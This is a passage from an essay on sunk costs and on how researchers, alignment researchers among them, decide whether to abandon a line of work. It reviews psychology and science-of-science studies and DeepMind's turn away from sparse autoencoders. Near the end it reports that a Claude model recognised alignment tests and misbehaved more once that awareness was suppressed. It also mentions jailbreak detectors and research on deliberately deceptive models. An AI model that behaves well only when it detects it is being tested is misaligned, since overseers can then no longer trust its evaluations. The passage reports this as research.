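Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. With an effect of that size, if a random person with a high sunk cost were paired with a random person with little or none, the first would be more inclined to continue about 64 per cent of the time.

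They separated two kinds of decision. In a utilisation decision, someone has paid for a thing and decides whether to use it, as with the theatre tickets. In a progress decision, someone decides whether to make the further investment needed to finish a project. The average effect was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress decisions are much closer to a choice about a research agenda.

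In the aircraft experiment, the share willing to build the plane rose from 17 to 85 per cent. By a standard conversion, that is an effect size of about 1.9, more than four times the average for projects. An average effect would have raised the share to 31 per cent. The experiment is therefore an unusually strong example to use when explaining why researchers don't change course.

An average effect could still change many decisions. If half of the researchers with nothing invested would continue a struggling project, an effect of 0.44 would raise that to about 69 per cent among those with a large sunk cost. If past investment never makes anyone stop, a little over a quarter of the invested researchers who continue would have stopped without it.

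Results also vary widely around the average. Roth and colleagues describe a treasure-hunting game in which most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. In a large field experiment in Zambia, the price households paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it. Roth and colleagues suggest that people feel less pressure to use a product they can store.

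Time had opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. The sunk-cost effect shrank when more time separated a payment from the decision to use what it had bought, which fits the theatre tickets, where the difference was clear only in the first half of the season. For projects, the effect was about 1.06 standard deviations larger when the gap between the first and later investments was long than when it was short, although the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 2.02. People may get over a single payment but not an investment they keep adding to, as a researcher does when she renews her grant every two years. Most of these gaps were in written scenarios, though, so participants read that years had passed without living through them.

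### Older people are less prone, at least with tickets

Senior people are usually older and have more investment and responsibility, and age seems to reduce the sunk-cost effect in at least some decisions. For utilisation decisions, Roth and colleagues found that the effect was 0.029 standard deviations smaller for each extra year in the average age of a study's participants. A ten-year difference would reduce it by 0.29 standard deviations, about half the average effect. They also cite a 2008 study by JoNell Strough and colleagues, in which older adults made the normatively correct choice more often than younger adults.

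This is direct evidence against the idea that people become more attached to sunk costs simply by getting older. It is weaker evidence about research, because Roth and colleagues found no clear effect of age on progress decisions. Their estimate allowed for ten extra years of age making the sunk-cost effect anywhere from 0.39 smaller to 0.86 larger. Many studies had not reported ages, so Roth and colleagues filled the gaps with averages, and most of the younger participants were business students. The effect in progress decisions was smaller in samples of non-students, but this could have been chance.

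A sixty-year-old who moved into alignment last spring may therefore have the benefit of age and little invested in an agenda. A thirty-three-year-old who founded her agenda at twenty-five has invested eight years in it and has her own decision to defend, without whatever protection age gives. Although younger, she is the more senior researcher in the sense that matters here. If she were less willing to change course than the sixty-year-old, either her youth or her investment could be the reason.

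Personal responsibility for the original decision and the amount invested do grow with seniority in this sense, but their effects are harder to assess. Roth and colleagues recorded whether participants were responsible for the original decision, but left this out of their final analysis after early tests showed that many of the recorded factors did not predict the size of the effect. Their averages therefore cannot show how much founding an agenda adds. Garland found that the effect rose steadily with the share of a budget spent, but theatre-goers who had paid $13 and $8 behaved alike, so we should not assume that eight years of investment have twice the effect of four.

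### Does thinking ability or expertise protect people?

Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy seems to offer little protection against it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs in their lectures and textbook that term. Their economics professor handed out the question, and 20 of them still chose the more expensive trip. About a third of psychology students did the same, whether or not they had taken an economics course. Roth and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from training in business or economics, although only three of their samples for progress decisions consisted of people with that training who were no longer students. Alignment researchers who know about the fallacy may therefore still be prone to it.

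The habit of checking a first impulse may help more. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people count letters in blocks of Latin words to earn a 10 per cent chance of winning $10, then offered to swap it for a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse lottery, 23 per cent kept it, compared with 7 per cent of the 197 who had received it without working.

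Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people override a quick but wrong answer, predicted who would keep the worse lottery. Accumulated knowledge also predicted this, but skill at abstract puzzles did not. Ronayne and colleagues argue that people need very little reasoning ability to reject a worse lottery once they notice that they should stop and think. Białek and colleagues found that cognitive reflection did not predict escalation, but their participants had not escalated, so there was little to predict.

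A long career gives a researcher more knowledge, which might help her, but it may also make her feel like an expert. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which working adults chose between two imaginary investment funds. Some then answered easy trivia questions, such as which country Toronto is in, to make them feel knowledgeable, while others answered hard ones. After learning that their fund had done badly, the people who felt like experts were less willing to switch.

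The article also reports that experienced cardiologists were more likely than less experienced ones to keep using drug-coated stents in unapproved cases after an official warning in 2006. Colleagues of the experienced cardiologists tended to follow them. Experienced doctors may have treated different patients or trusted their own results, so the pattern may not be a sunk cost effect. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for either study, and the trivia experiment changed how expert people felt without changing what they knew about investing. At most, the two studies suggest that confidence can make people slower to respond to bad news. A senior researcher whose confidence comes from many tested predictions has better grounds for it than one whose confidence comes from invitations to speak at conferences.

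### Years of work instead of money

Alignment researchers mostly invest time and effort, while most of the experiments concern money. Roth and colleagues left out studies of time and effort unless the experimenters had put a price on an hour, so their averages provide almost no evidence about years of unpriced work.

Fewer studies have examined sunk time than sunk money, and their findings have changed. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that people choosing between projects ignored sunk time but not sunk money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated his studies with 821 Americans. In the project scenario, on a scale where 0 means no association, Soman had found 0.02 for time and 0.32 for money. The replication found 0.32 for time and 0.23 for money. In a separate scenario about theatre and concert tickets, sunk time still had a weaker effect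 than sunk money. The project scenario is the better guide to research, and it suggests that time can hold people to a course at least as strongly as money.

Results for mental effort are also mixed. In 2009, Marcus Cunha and Fabio Caldieraro reported in *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* that people who had worked harder to choose a product were more likely to keep it when a slightly better one appeared. Ross Otto later failed to reproduce the finding in three attempts. Those studies tested a choice between finished products. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, including Otto, (2026) tested projects that people had to keep working on.

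The participants, 36 in a laboratory and 89 online, solved arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects with a 40, 50 or 60 per cent chance of success. Some projects needed one problem and others needed two. People were more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project than if they faced an otherwise identical choice for the first time. A harder first problem made them more likely to continue than an easier one, but only when the next problem was also hard.

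This is the best experimental evidence here that effort alone can commit someone to a project. But participants reached the second problem only if they had agreed to do the first, so they may already have felt more willing on those occasions. The effort also lasted only seconds, whereas a researcher may have built a career on an agenda and hired people to work on it.

None of the studies discussed here examined scientists deciding whether to continue their own research programmes. The closest evidence is on bank lenders, who made real professional decisions about loans that had started to fail, but loans have repayment dates, unlike research agendas. An experiment on scientists would also have to separate the influence of the years already invested from the value of the skills gained in those years.

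A study could compare founders with successors who inherit the same staff, equipment and disappointing results. If successors dropped more projects, researchers would need to follow both the surviving and the ended projects to see whether successors had quit too soon, as the poker players who inherited their bets often did.

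## What do working scientists do when their line of work is challenged?

In laboratory studies of sunk costs, volunteers lose nothing by giving up an imaginary aircraft. Scientists do lose something real when they give up a theory or a line of work, so the record of what they have done is a useful check on the laboratory findings. After bad news, what scientists work on may not reflect what they believe. The lie-detection researcher could lower her estimate of her agenda's chances from 80 per cent to 40 and still carry on, because she would lose her staff if she left or because she knows of nothing better.

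### Darwin, oxygen and moving continents

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, tested Planck's remark on British scientists' responses to Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The few who still rejected evolution after 1869, ten years after the book came out, were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who accepted it within the decade, age in 1859 had no relation to how quickly they did so.

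Later writers have cited the study both for Planck and against him. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, cites an analysis of 78 scientists' written opinions between 1859 and 1869 that found no influence of age. To see how both readings can arise, suppose that a field has 50 younger and 50 older members, and that after ten years one of the younger and four of the older still reject a new theory. Someone who looks only at the five holdouts will think Planck was right, because four of them are older, even though 46 of the 50 older scientists have changed their minds.

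New theories have also won acceptance too quickly for the older generation to have died first. Mercier points out that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory within a few years once it could explain the main phenomena, and that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. Even Planck's own experience fits his remark badly, since his early work on heat was accepted in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who did much to win the argument, was fourteen years older.

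The most informative test is Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), because Messeri measured years into a career, which is closer to seniority than age is. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find out when each began to assume in their work that continents move. Until the mid-1960s, most of their colleagues thought the idea disreputable. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not, and the 1964 adopters were twenty-three years further. After strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, the gap narrowed and then reversed, as younger scientists adopted the idea in large numbers.

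Messeri's explanation is that adopting a heretical theory harms a scientist's professional standing, and established scientists can better withstand that harm. Once the theory is respectable, the harm lessens, and younger scientists, who are less attached to the old view, adopt it faster. He found a similar sequence in H. Gilman McCann's data on French chemistry. Lavoisier's first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists became more likely to use his theory only after 1785.

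This is good evidence against the idea that long experience makes people unable to accept a radical theory. It is weaker evidence that senior scientists choose radical theories well, because Messeri and Hull studied theories that turned out to be right. If senior scientists adopt unpopular ideas freely because they risk little by it, they presumably adopt many that fail. There were also few early adopters in geology, so a few individuals could account for much of the nineteen-year gap.

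Accepting somebody else's radical idea is also easier than producing one. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports research in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones. It compares them with Einstein, who changed physics in his twenties and later campaigned against quantum mechanics. Steimer, in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, adds that older scientists became more creative at linking previously unconnected work, although they drew on familiar references. Senior researchers may therefore be better placed to attempt work that combines existing ideas than work that replaces them. The age at which people do their most radical work is in dispute, however, since Hektoen International quotes a finding that middle-aged scientists were the most likely to make revolutionary discoveries.

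### Changing one's mind in private and in public

Replication challenges psychologists much more directly than a new theory does, because another team repeats a study and may not find the effect. McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies*, asked research psychologists how strongly they believed in particular effects before and after four large replication projects reported their results. The psychologists changed their beliefs by about as much as they had predicted they would. They did not become more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their existing beliefs.

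McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that people with a personal investment in an effect changed their beliefs less. That counts against sunk investment as a general cause of stubborn belief, at least when the new evidence is large and clear. But everyone changed their beliefs less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the replications. Psychologists may give such evidence too little weight, or they may have had reasonable doubts about the replications. The stakes were also low. A researcher who decides that one effect is smaller than she thought can carry on with her work as before, whereas one who loses faith in the assumption behind an agenda she founded may have to close her laboratory.

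The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to describe a published finding of their own that they no longer believed because of a flaw in theory or method for which they took responsibility. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) published thirteen of these statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They also surveyed 316 researchers from several disciplines, of whom 44 per cent said that they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. The doubt had become public in fewer than a fifth of those cases. The respondents were volunteers, and people who have had such doubts may be more willing to answer a survey about them, so the 44 per cent is probably too high for scientists in general. Self-selection is less likely to explain why so few of the doubts became public, because people who volunteer for such a survey should be unusually willing to admit mistakes.

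Fear of the consequences could explain why they kept quiet. *The Retraction Penalty* measured what happened to scientists' earlier papers after a journal retracted one of their articles. The retracted paper itself lost 2.88 citations a year on average, compared with similar papers. When somebody else had exposed the problem, each earlier paper lost only 0.091 citations a year, but the average author had 25.9 earlier papers, so together they lost

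0.091 × 25.9 ≈ 2.36

citations a year. Five or more years later, the combined loss had grown to 5.39. Authors who reported the error themselves escaped the damage to their earlier work. A scientist who expects someone to find her mistake is therefore better off announcing it. If nobody is likely to look, as on an agenda with only a handful of researchers, she is safer saying nothing.

The rest of the field does not force scientists to respond to a challenge either. According to *Self-correction in science*, a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. Some citations after a failed replication will be critical, but psychologists still seem to lower their opinion of a finding in private without doing much to remove it from the literature.

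### Measuring a change of direction

Scientists who change what they work on leave traces in the papers they cite. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), count how often each journal appears in the reference lists of an author's papers from the previous three years, and compare these counts with the reference list of a new paper. If aᵢ is the number of references to journal i in the earlier papers and bᵢ the number in the new one, then

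pivot = 1 − Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The pivot score runs from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when it cites none of them. For example, if a scientist's earlier papers cite journal X eight times and journal Y six times, and her new paper cites X eight times and journal Z six times, the numerator is 64 and each square root is 10. Her pivot score is therefore 1 − 64/(10 × 10), or 0.36.

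Hill and colleagues applied the measure to 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They called a paper a hit if it was among the most cited 5 per cent from its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty has grown over the past five decades. It appears in nearly every field and at every career stage, and is slightly steeper for scientists further into their careers.

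Hill and colleagues also found no advantage for large pivots among the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers. Large pivots therefore don't seem to work like radical bets, which would produce fewer ordinary hits but more of the very best papers.

The check would hardly detect a kind of bet that succeeds once in a million attempts, because even one in a thousand of 25.8 million papers is 25,800 papers. A pivot can also be large without being a radical bet, as when someone moves from an obscure subject to a fashionable one at little risk. If the lie-detection researcher dropped her agenda to study how weaker models can monitor stronger ones, she would probably still cite the same machine learning conferences and score close to 0. She would score much higher if she kept her method and tried it on psychiatric interviews.

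The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought that the work did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the penalty. The evaluator also questioned defining areas of research by journal instead of by field.

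Hill and colleagues have a good answer to the last point. In a supplementary analysis, they repeat the measurement with 154 fields in place of 40,225 journals. On this coarser scale only 5 per cent of papers have a pivot above 0.5, but the penalty remains. It also remains when they compare a paper with everything its author had published before, instead of only the previous three years' work. To check whether some large pivots came from confusing two people with the same name, they took ten authors with a pivot above 0.95 and compared 158 papers by hand with CVs and online profiles. Nearly all of the papers belonged to the right person.

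Timing is a more serious concern, since citations arrive slowly and may arrive more slowly for unfamiliar work. *Is novel research worth doing*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, warns that short-term citations may understate what novel papers eventually achieve. Yet the novel papers in its sample received slightly more citations in their first year than others did, so readers do not seem to penalize novelty itself. A researcher can write a novel paper within their own expertise, and the penalty may come from moving away from that expertise. Hill and colleagues also found that research further from a scientist's past work was less likely to be published and, for patents, had less market value. Both results make it harder to attribute the penalty entirely to citation habits.

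Whether a move is worthwhile also depends on how long the researcher takes to recover. In the earlier calculation, a researcher who achieved nothing during a year of retraining needed 3.5 years to make up for the lost work. The hit rate for the largest pivots is about 30 per cent of the rate for the smallest. If she instead worked at 30 per cent of her new rate for one year, she would need only about 2.5 years. If she worked at that level for three years, she would need more than seven. Hill and colleagues measured the drop for papers at a given distance from their authors' recent work, so their results don't show how many years a particular person takes to recover.

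### What happens to people who are pushed

Scientists who pivot may differ from those who stay, because scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to leave it. Their next papers might have done poorly on any topic. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists out of their line of work whether or not they were doing well. They matched a public list of retractions to their database and found 13,455 retracted papers. They then followed scientists who had built on one of these papers but had not written it, and compared them with similar scientists who had not relied on it.

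After the retraction, the scientists who had relied on the paper moved further from their previous work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their new papers fell, even though the mistake was someone else's. So scientists do change direction when work they relied on is retracted.

The fall in impact may be larger than it would be for researchers who chose to move. A researcher who has found a promising new direction is in a better position than one whose old direction has just collapsed, and a retraction may also damage the standing of everyone who relied on the paper. The COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, drew researchers towards an urgent subject without discrediting their earlier work. Some moved much further than others, and three authors whom Hill and colleagues use as illustrations had pivots of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95 in their COVID papers. The penalty appeared there too, even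 though journals and readers badly wanted the work.

A retraction is also a much clearer sign of failure than most alignment researchers will get. The evidence on retractions shows that scientists can respond to a definite failure, but it is a poor guide to how they respond to an ambiguous one.

### When a field speeds up

Whether a scientist benefits from staying close to her expertise also depends on how fast her field is changing. In the study of Soviet mathematics mentioned earlier, Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists did better relative to generalists as the pace of change rose. The pace rose most in areas where Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead of their Western colleagues, from whom they had worked largely apart before 1989.

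Their explanation is that a slow field has already used most of its own ideas, so people who can bring in ideas from elsewhere have an advantage, while in a fast field the advantage goes to people who can understand the newest results. The speed-up came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which was outside mathematicians' control, so it is unlikely to reflect the ambitions of those in the study. But nobody assigned mathematicians to be specialists or generalists, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

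Bao and colleagues saw a different pattern in machine learning, where researchers who kept to their earlier work after 2012 lost ground in citations. Soviet results added theorems that a specialist in the West could use with the skills she already had, whereas deep learning replaced many of the methods in which machine learning researchers had specialised. Specialisation seems to help when new knowledge extends the old, but not when it makes the old unnecessary.

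For a senior alignment researcher, how quickly new models are released therefore matters less than whether her knowledge still applies to them. Her eight years of experience become more valuable if each new model gives her better material for testing her detectors. If developers begin to build models that reason in a form her detectors cannot read, that experience would suddenly lose much of its value, and the people with the most experience of the old models would have the most to relearn.

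### Minds or incentives?

Many economists would explain this behavior by scientists' incentives rather than by how they think. On their view, scientists see the alternatives well enough but stay with their topics because switching would set them back and their institutions reward steady work. The pivot penalty makes this view plausible, since a scientist who expects her hit rate to fall by two-thirds if she switches has an ordinary reason to stay.

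In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health mostly fund research on topics that scientists propose, but they also announce money for particular topics. Myers compared those topics with the previous work of scientists who did and did not apply, to estimate how much more expected funding it took to attract people whose work was less similar. For example, suppose a $2 million grant has a one in five chance of success, so applying is worth $400,000 in expectation. If scientists whose work is a certain distance from the topic ignore that offer but apply when it is worth $600,000, they need somewhere between $400,000 and $600,000 in expected funding to switch.

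Myers found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly, and concluded that the switching costs of science are large. Failure to think of the alternative cannot be the main reason, because the funding announcement described it and offered to pay for it. But the amount of money doesn't show why the scientists were reluctant. A scientist might demand a large sum because she would have to rebuild her laboratory, because she thought the new topic was a dead end, or because she could not bear to abandon ten years of work. Myers also found that the benefits of targeted grants may exceed their extra cost, because the grants attracted more productive scientists.

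Job security also affects whether researchers leave a challenged line of work. Diamond (2008), in *Economics of Science*, describes Aloysius Siow's argument that specialising is risky because a subfield can suddenly become obsolete, and that without tenure academics would specialise too little. Tenure protects people whose specialism has become obsolete, so it makes leaving less risky but also makes staying more comfortable. Diamond warns that economists can produce many clever explanations of tenure that fit the same facts, so it is better to look at what people do once they have tenure.

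*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) follows more than 12,000 American academics. After they received tenure, they produced more novel work and fewer highly cited papers. The change came in the year of tenure, even when Tripodi and colleagues compared people at the same career age who had received it at different times. Getting tenure does not suddenly loosen a person's schemas, so these academics had apparently been able to do more unusual work before and had held back until their jobs were secure. Messeri's senior geologists fit the same pattern.

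Other people can also affect a scientist's incentives. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figures had lived. After a death, the dead scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while non-collaborators published about 8 per cent more. Many of these non-collaborators came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

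Azoulay and colleagues measured outsiders who had stayed away from a field until its star died. Planck was describing a different group, opponents who would not change their minds, though people often cite the study as proof that he was right. The outsiders were presumably open-minded enough, since they had work to contribute as soon as the star was gone. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used formal power to keep them out, because few stars held a position that controlled grants or journals when they died. They suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in her own field. Outsiders entered less often where the star's surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled grants or journals.

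The study also does not show that the stars were entrenched. A leader who welcomed every new idea might still deter newcomers by being so good that they saw no point in competing. Collaborators may have published less because they had lost a co-author rather than because they could not adapt. For alignment, the finding suggests that a founder can affect how many radical ideas a field tries even if she is never wrong about her own. If young researchers avoid deception research because she dominates it, persuading her to change her mind would not bring them in.

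The pivot penalty gives scientists an incentive to stay in their field, but entrenched thinking could cause part of the penalty itself, as when a researcher applies her old assumptions in a new field where they do not fit. This makes the penalty less useful than it first appears for separating the effects of entrenchment from those of incentives. Entrenchment is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the doctoral applicants mentioned earlier face a similar penalty and have had little time to become entrenched. Readers may also overlook good work by newcomers. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarises a *Nature* editorial, which argued that institutions should encourage and reward a willingness to explore. Rewards would correct an injustice if readers are overlooking good work, but if the work is worse, they would make pivoting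 more pleasant for scientists without making it more productive.

The findings that best separate the explanations are those where incentives change but thinking doesn't, or the reverse. Tenure abruptly changes a scientist's incentives but not her knowledge, and her behaviour changes too. The scientists who lost confidence in their findings without announcing it had changed their minds, so something other than belief in those findings must have kept them silent. The chess masters who missed a shorter mate, however, had every incentive to find it, so incentives don't explain the mistake.

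The evidence from working scientists therefore suggests that they usually stay with a line of work because of incentives and switching costs, and that fixed ideas explain a smaller number of holdouts, such as the opponents of evolution in 1870. The evidence for the role of incentives and switching costs is stronger for starting risky, radical work than for abandoning it. Scientists with secure positions took up unpopular theories early and did more unusual work, but none of these studies tracked how long such scientists took to give up their own unusual work after it failed.

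A funder could collect the missing evidence by guaranteeing a group of senior researchers salary and staff for five years, whatever they chose to work on, and asking them every six months for a confidential estimate of their agenda's chances of success. If the estimates fell after bad results and the researchers changed agendas, ordinary career pressure would have been the main obstacle to changing before. If the estimates fell and they stayed, they might be protecting past work or might know of nothing better to work on. If the estimates stayed high while informed outsiders lowered theirs, either the researchers were entrenched or they knew something the outsiders did not, and only later results could show which.

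## What have leaders of alignment agendas done when progress stalled?

Two groups of senior alignment researchers have explained in public why they gave up a radical bet. In 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, stopped putting its main effort into finding new foundations for AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Other researchers saw much the same evidence and carried on.

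### DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to explain what the network does. The most ambitious want to understand a network fully enough to rule out hidden deception. But the numbers don't line up neatly with concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a mixture of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope each item stands for a concept people recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

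Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them, the two main goals it gave in an early progress update. The team judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could reconstruct the model's activity from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the method became useful. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

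The team then tried the method on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in early 2025. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. They expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

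The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a fitted weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one item from the autoencoder could not fit even the training data. A detector that used about 20 items could fit the training data, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

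Smith and colleagues first suspected their autoencoders' training data, much as the lie-detection researcher suspected hers. They had not trained the autoencoders on real conversations, so they trained new ones that way. This closed only about half of the gap, and they treated the rest as evidence against the method. The autoencoders did help them notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences before the comparison, which was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on those differences.

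Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but said it was not enough on its own to make them change direction. Other groups had also reported failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent successes they had seen with sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat simple methods.

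Several weak results can together justify a large change of mind under the rule for updating odds described earlier. If each of four failures is 1.5 times as likely when the method is not a breakthrough as when it is, together they cut the odds of a breakthrough by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. This assumes the failures are independent, which is doubtful when research groups use similar models and tools.

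The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and turned to comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to autoencoders if they found a particularly important and tractable line of research, or if there was significant progress on some of the method's main flaws. They admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

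### Were less invested researchers quicker to change their minds?

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at MIT, did much of the work that counted against autoencoders. They had published a more favourable post on the subject a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their new results as "substantially more negative". They had tested autoencoders where they expected them to help, such as when training data were scarce or wrongly labelled. Promising results kept appearing, then vanished when they looked harder for a strong rival method. They found this discouraging, because, as they put it in the same post, "we really wanted SAEs to win!" (SAEs are sparse autoencoders.)

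They changed their minds within months, but so did the leaders of the DeepMind team. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored the MIT paper, so two people with a large stake in autoencoders helped produce the evidence against autoencoders. The two groups shared data and conversations, so it's impossible to tell whether having less invested made anyone change their mind faster. The case does show that the researchers with more invested didn't need to wait for outsiders to prove them wrong.

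However, interest in using autoencoders on language models took off only after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, so the DeepMind team had spent little more than a year on them when it changed course. Giving up a year's work on a method is easier than giving up an eight-year agenda. Complete reverse-engineering was an older and larger commitment than autoencoders.

### DeepMind gives up complete reverse-engineering

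By July 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of his field was probably dead, according to the summary of his interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin. He no longer saw a way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies into deploying human-level ones. In the summary's words, his view had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

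In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and measure its progress with proxy tasks.

One stated reason was that models now did things that safety researchers had only predicted, such as recognising when someone was testing them, so there was more to study directly. The team was also disappointed with its own and others' progress on reverse-engineering. Larger autoencoders still left errors that showed no sign of going away, and most existing techniques worked poorly on models that reason for a long time and use tools.

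The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests, but had detected that they were tests. Researchers calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model worked. The misbehaviour rate then rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple technique, despite years of collective work on them. The DeepMind team concluded that partial understanding can be enough for useful work, but warned that subtracting such a pattern could in principle cause misbehaviour by itself.

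Google DeepMind's team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its work on autoencoders, and that it could have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. It also admitted a bias towards "fancy" techniques that were satisfying to work on. The team thinks it was wrong to spend so long improving a score without checking what the score meant, but it doesn't say that it was wrong to try autoencoders.

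### Did DeepMind give up a radical bet for a safer one?

By Nanda's own description, his team changed its approach and no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering. In the post describing the change, the team asked whether it was just giving up, and answered that in a strict sense it was. But it did not think it had given up on making AGI go well, and considered the new approach a better way to do that.

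A small change in the odds can justify moving from complete reverse-engineering to practical work. Suppose that complete reverse-engineering would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, and that practical work has a 40 per cent chance of producing something worth 10. Practical work is then worth 4 units on average, so reverse-engineering is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 4 per cent. A researcher who lowers their estimate of that chance from 5 per cent to 3 per cent should therefore switch. Nobody can measure the chance that precisely, so two careful people with the same evidence could easily make opposite choices.

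The team also called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" for the field as a whole, and thought the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on something else. Its members disagreed about how much room to leave for curiosity-driven work, but agreed that some of the field should do it. This fits Kitcher's argument for dividing a field's labour, provided enough people stay with the radical bet.

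Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have forecast how mechanics would change the world, even after inventing it. So a researcher who considers only work expected to be useful within ten years may never start such a project. Ngo also wrote of the wider AI safety field that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He later clarified that he was mainly criticising work on evaluations, forecasting and policy, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of it.

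Rohin Shah, one of Nanda's colleagues at DeepMind, replied that many people simply believe a series of partial measures can greatly reduce the risk. They think most progress happens this way, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure of that in advance. Ngo replied that such work succeeds only if people get lucky, and that it can also do harm. They disagreed about how much protection partial understanding gives, and neither side could settle that by pointing to the other's motives.

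The DeepMind team denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. It said it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had argued for a similar approach. Readers can check what those outsiders argued, but not how much autonomy the team had.

The team also gave up less by changing direction than it would have by leaving interpretability. Its members kept their jobs and access to advanced models, and much of their skill at working with model internals still applied. Their case shows that senior researchers can abandon a radical bet when they lose little by switching, but it is weaker evidence about researchers who would have to dismiss their staff and learn a new field.

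### The case for staying with ambitious interpretability

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) in a personal capacity, writing that "the reports of [ambitious mechanistic interpretability's] death have been greatly exaggerated".

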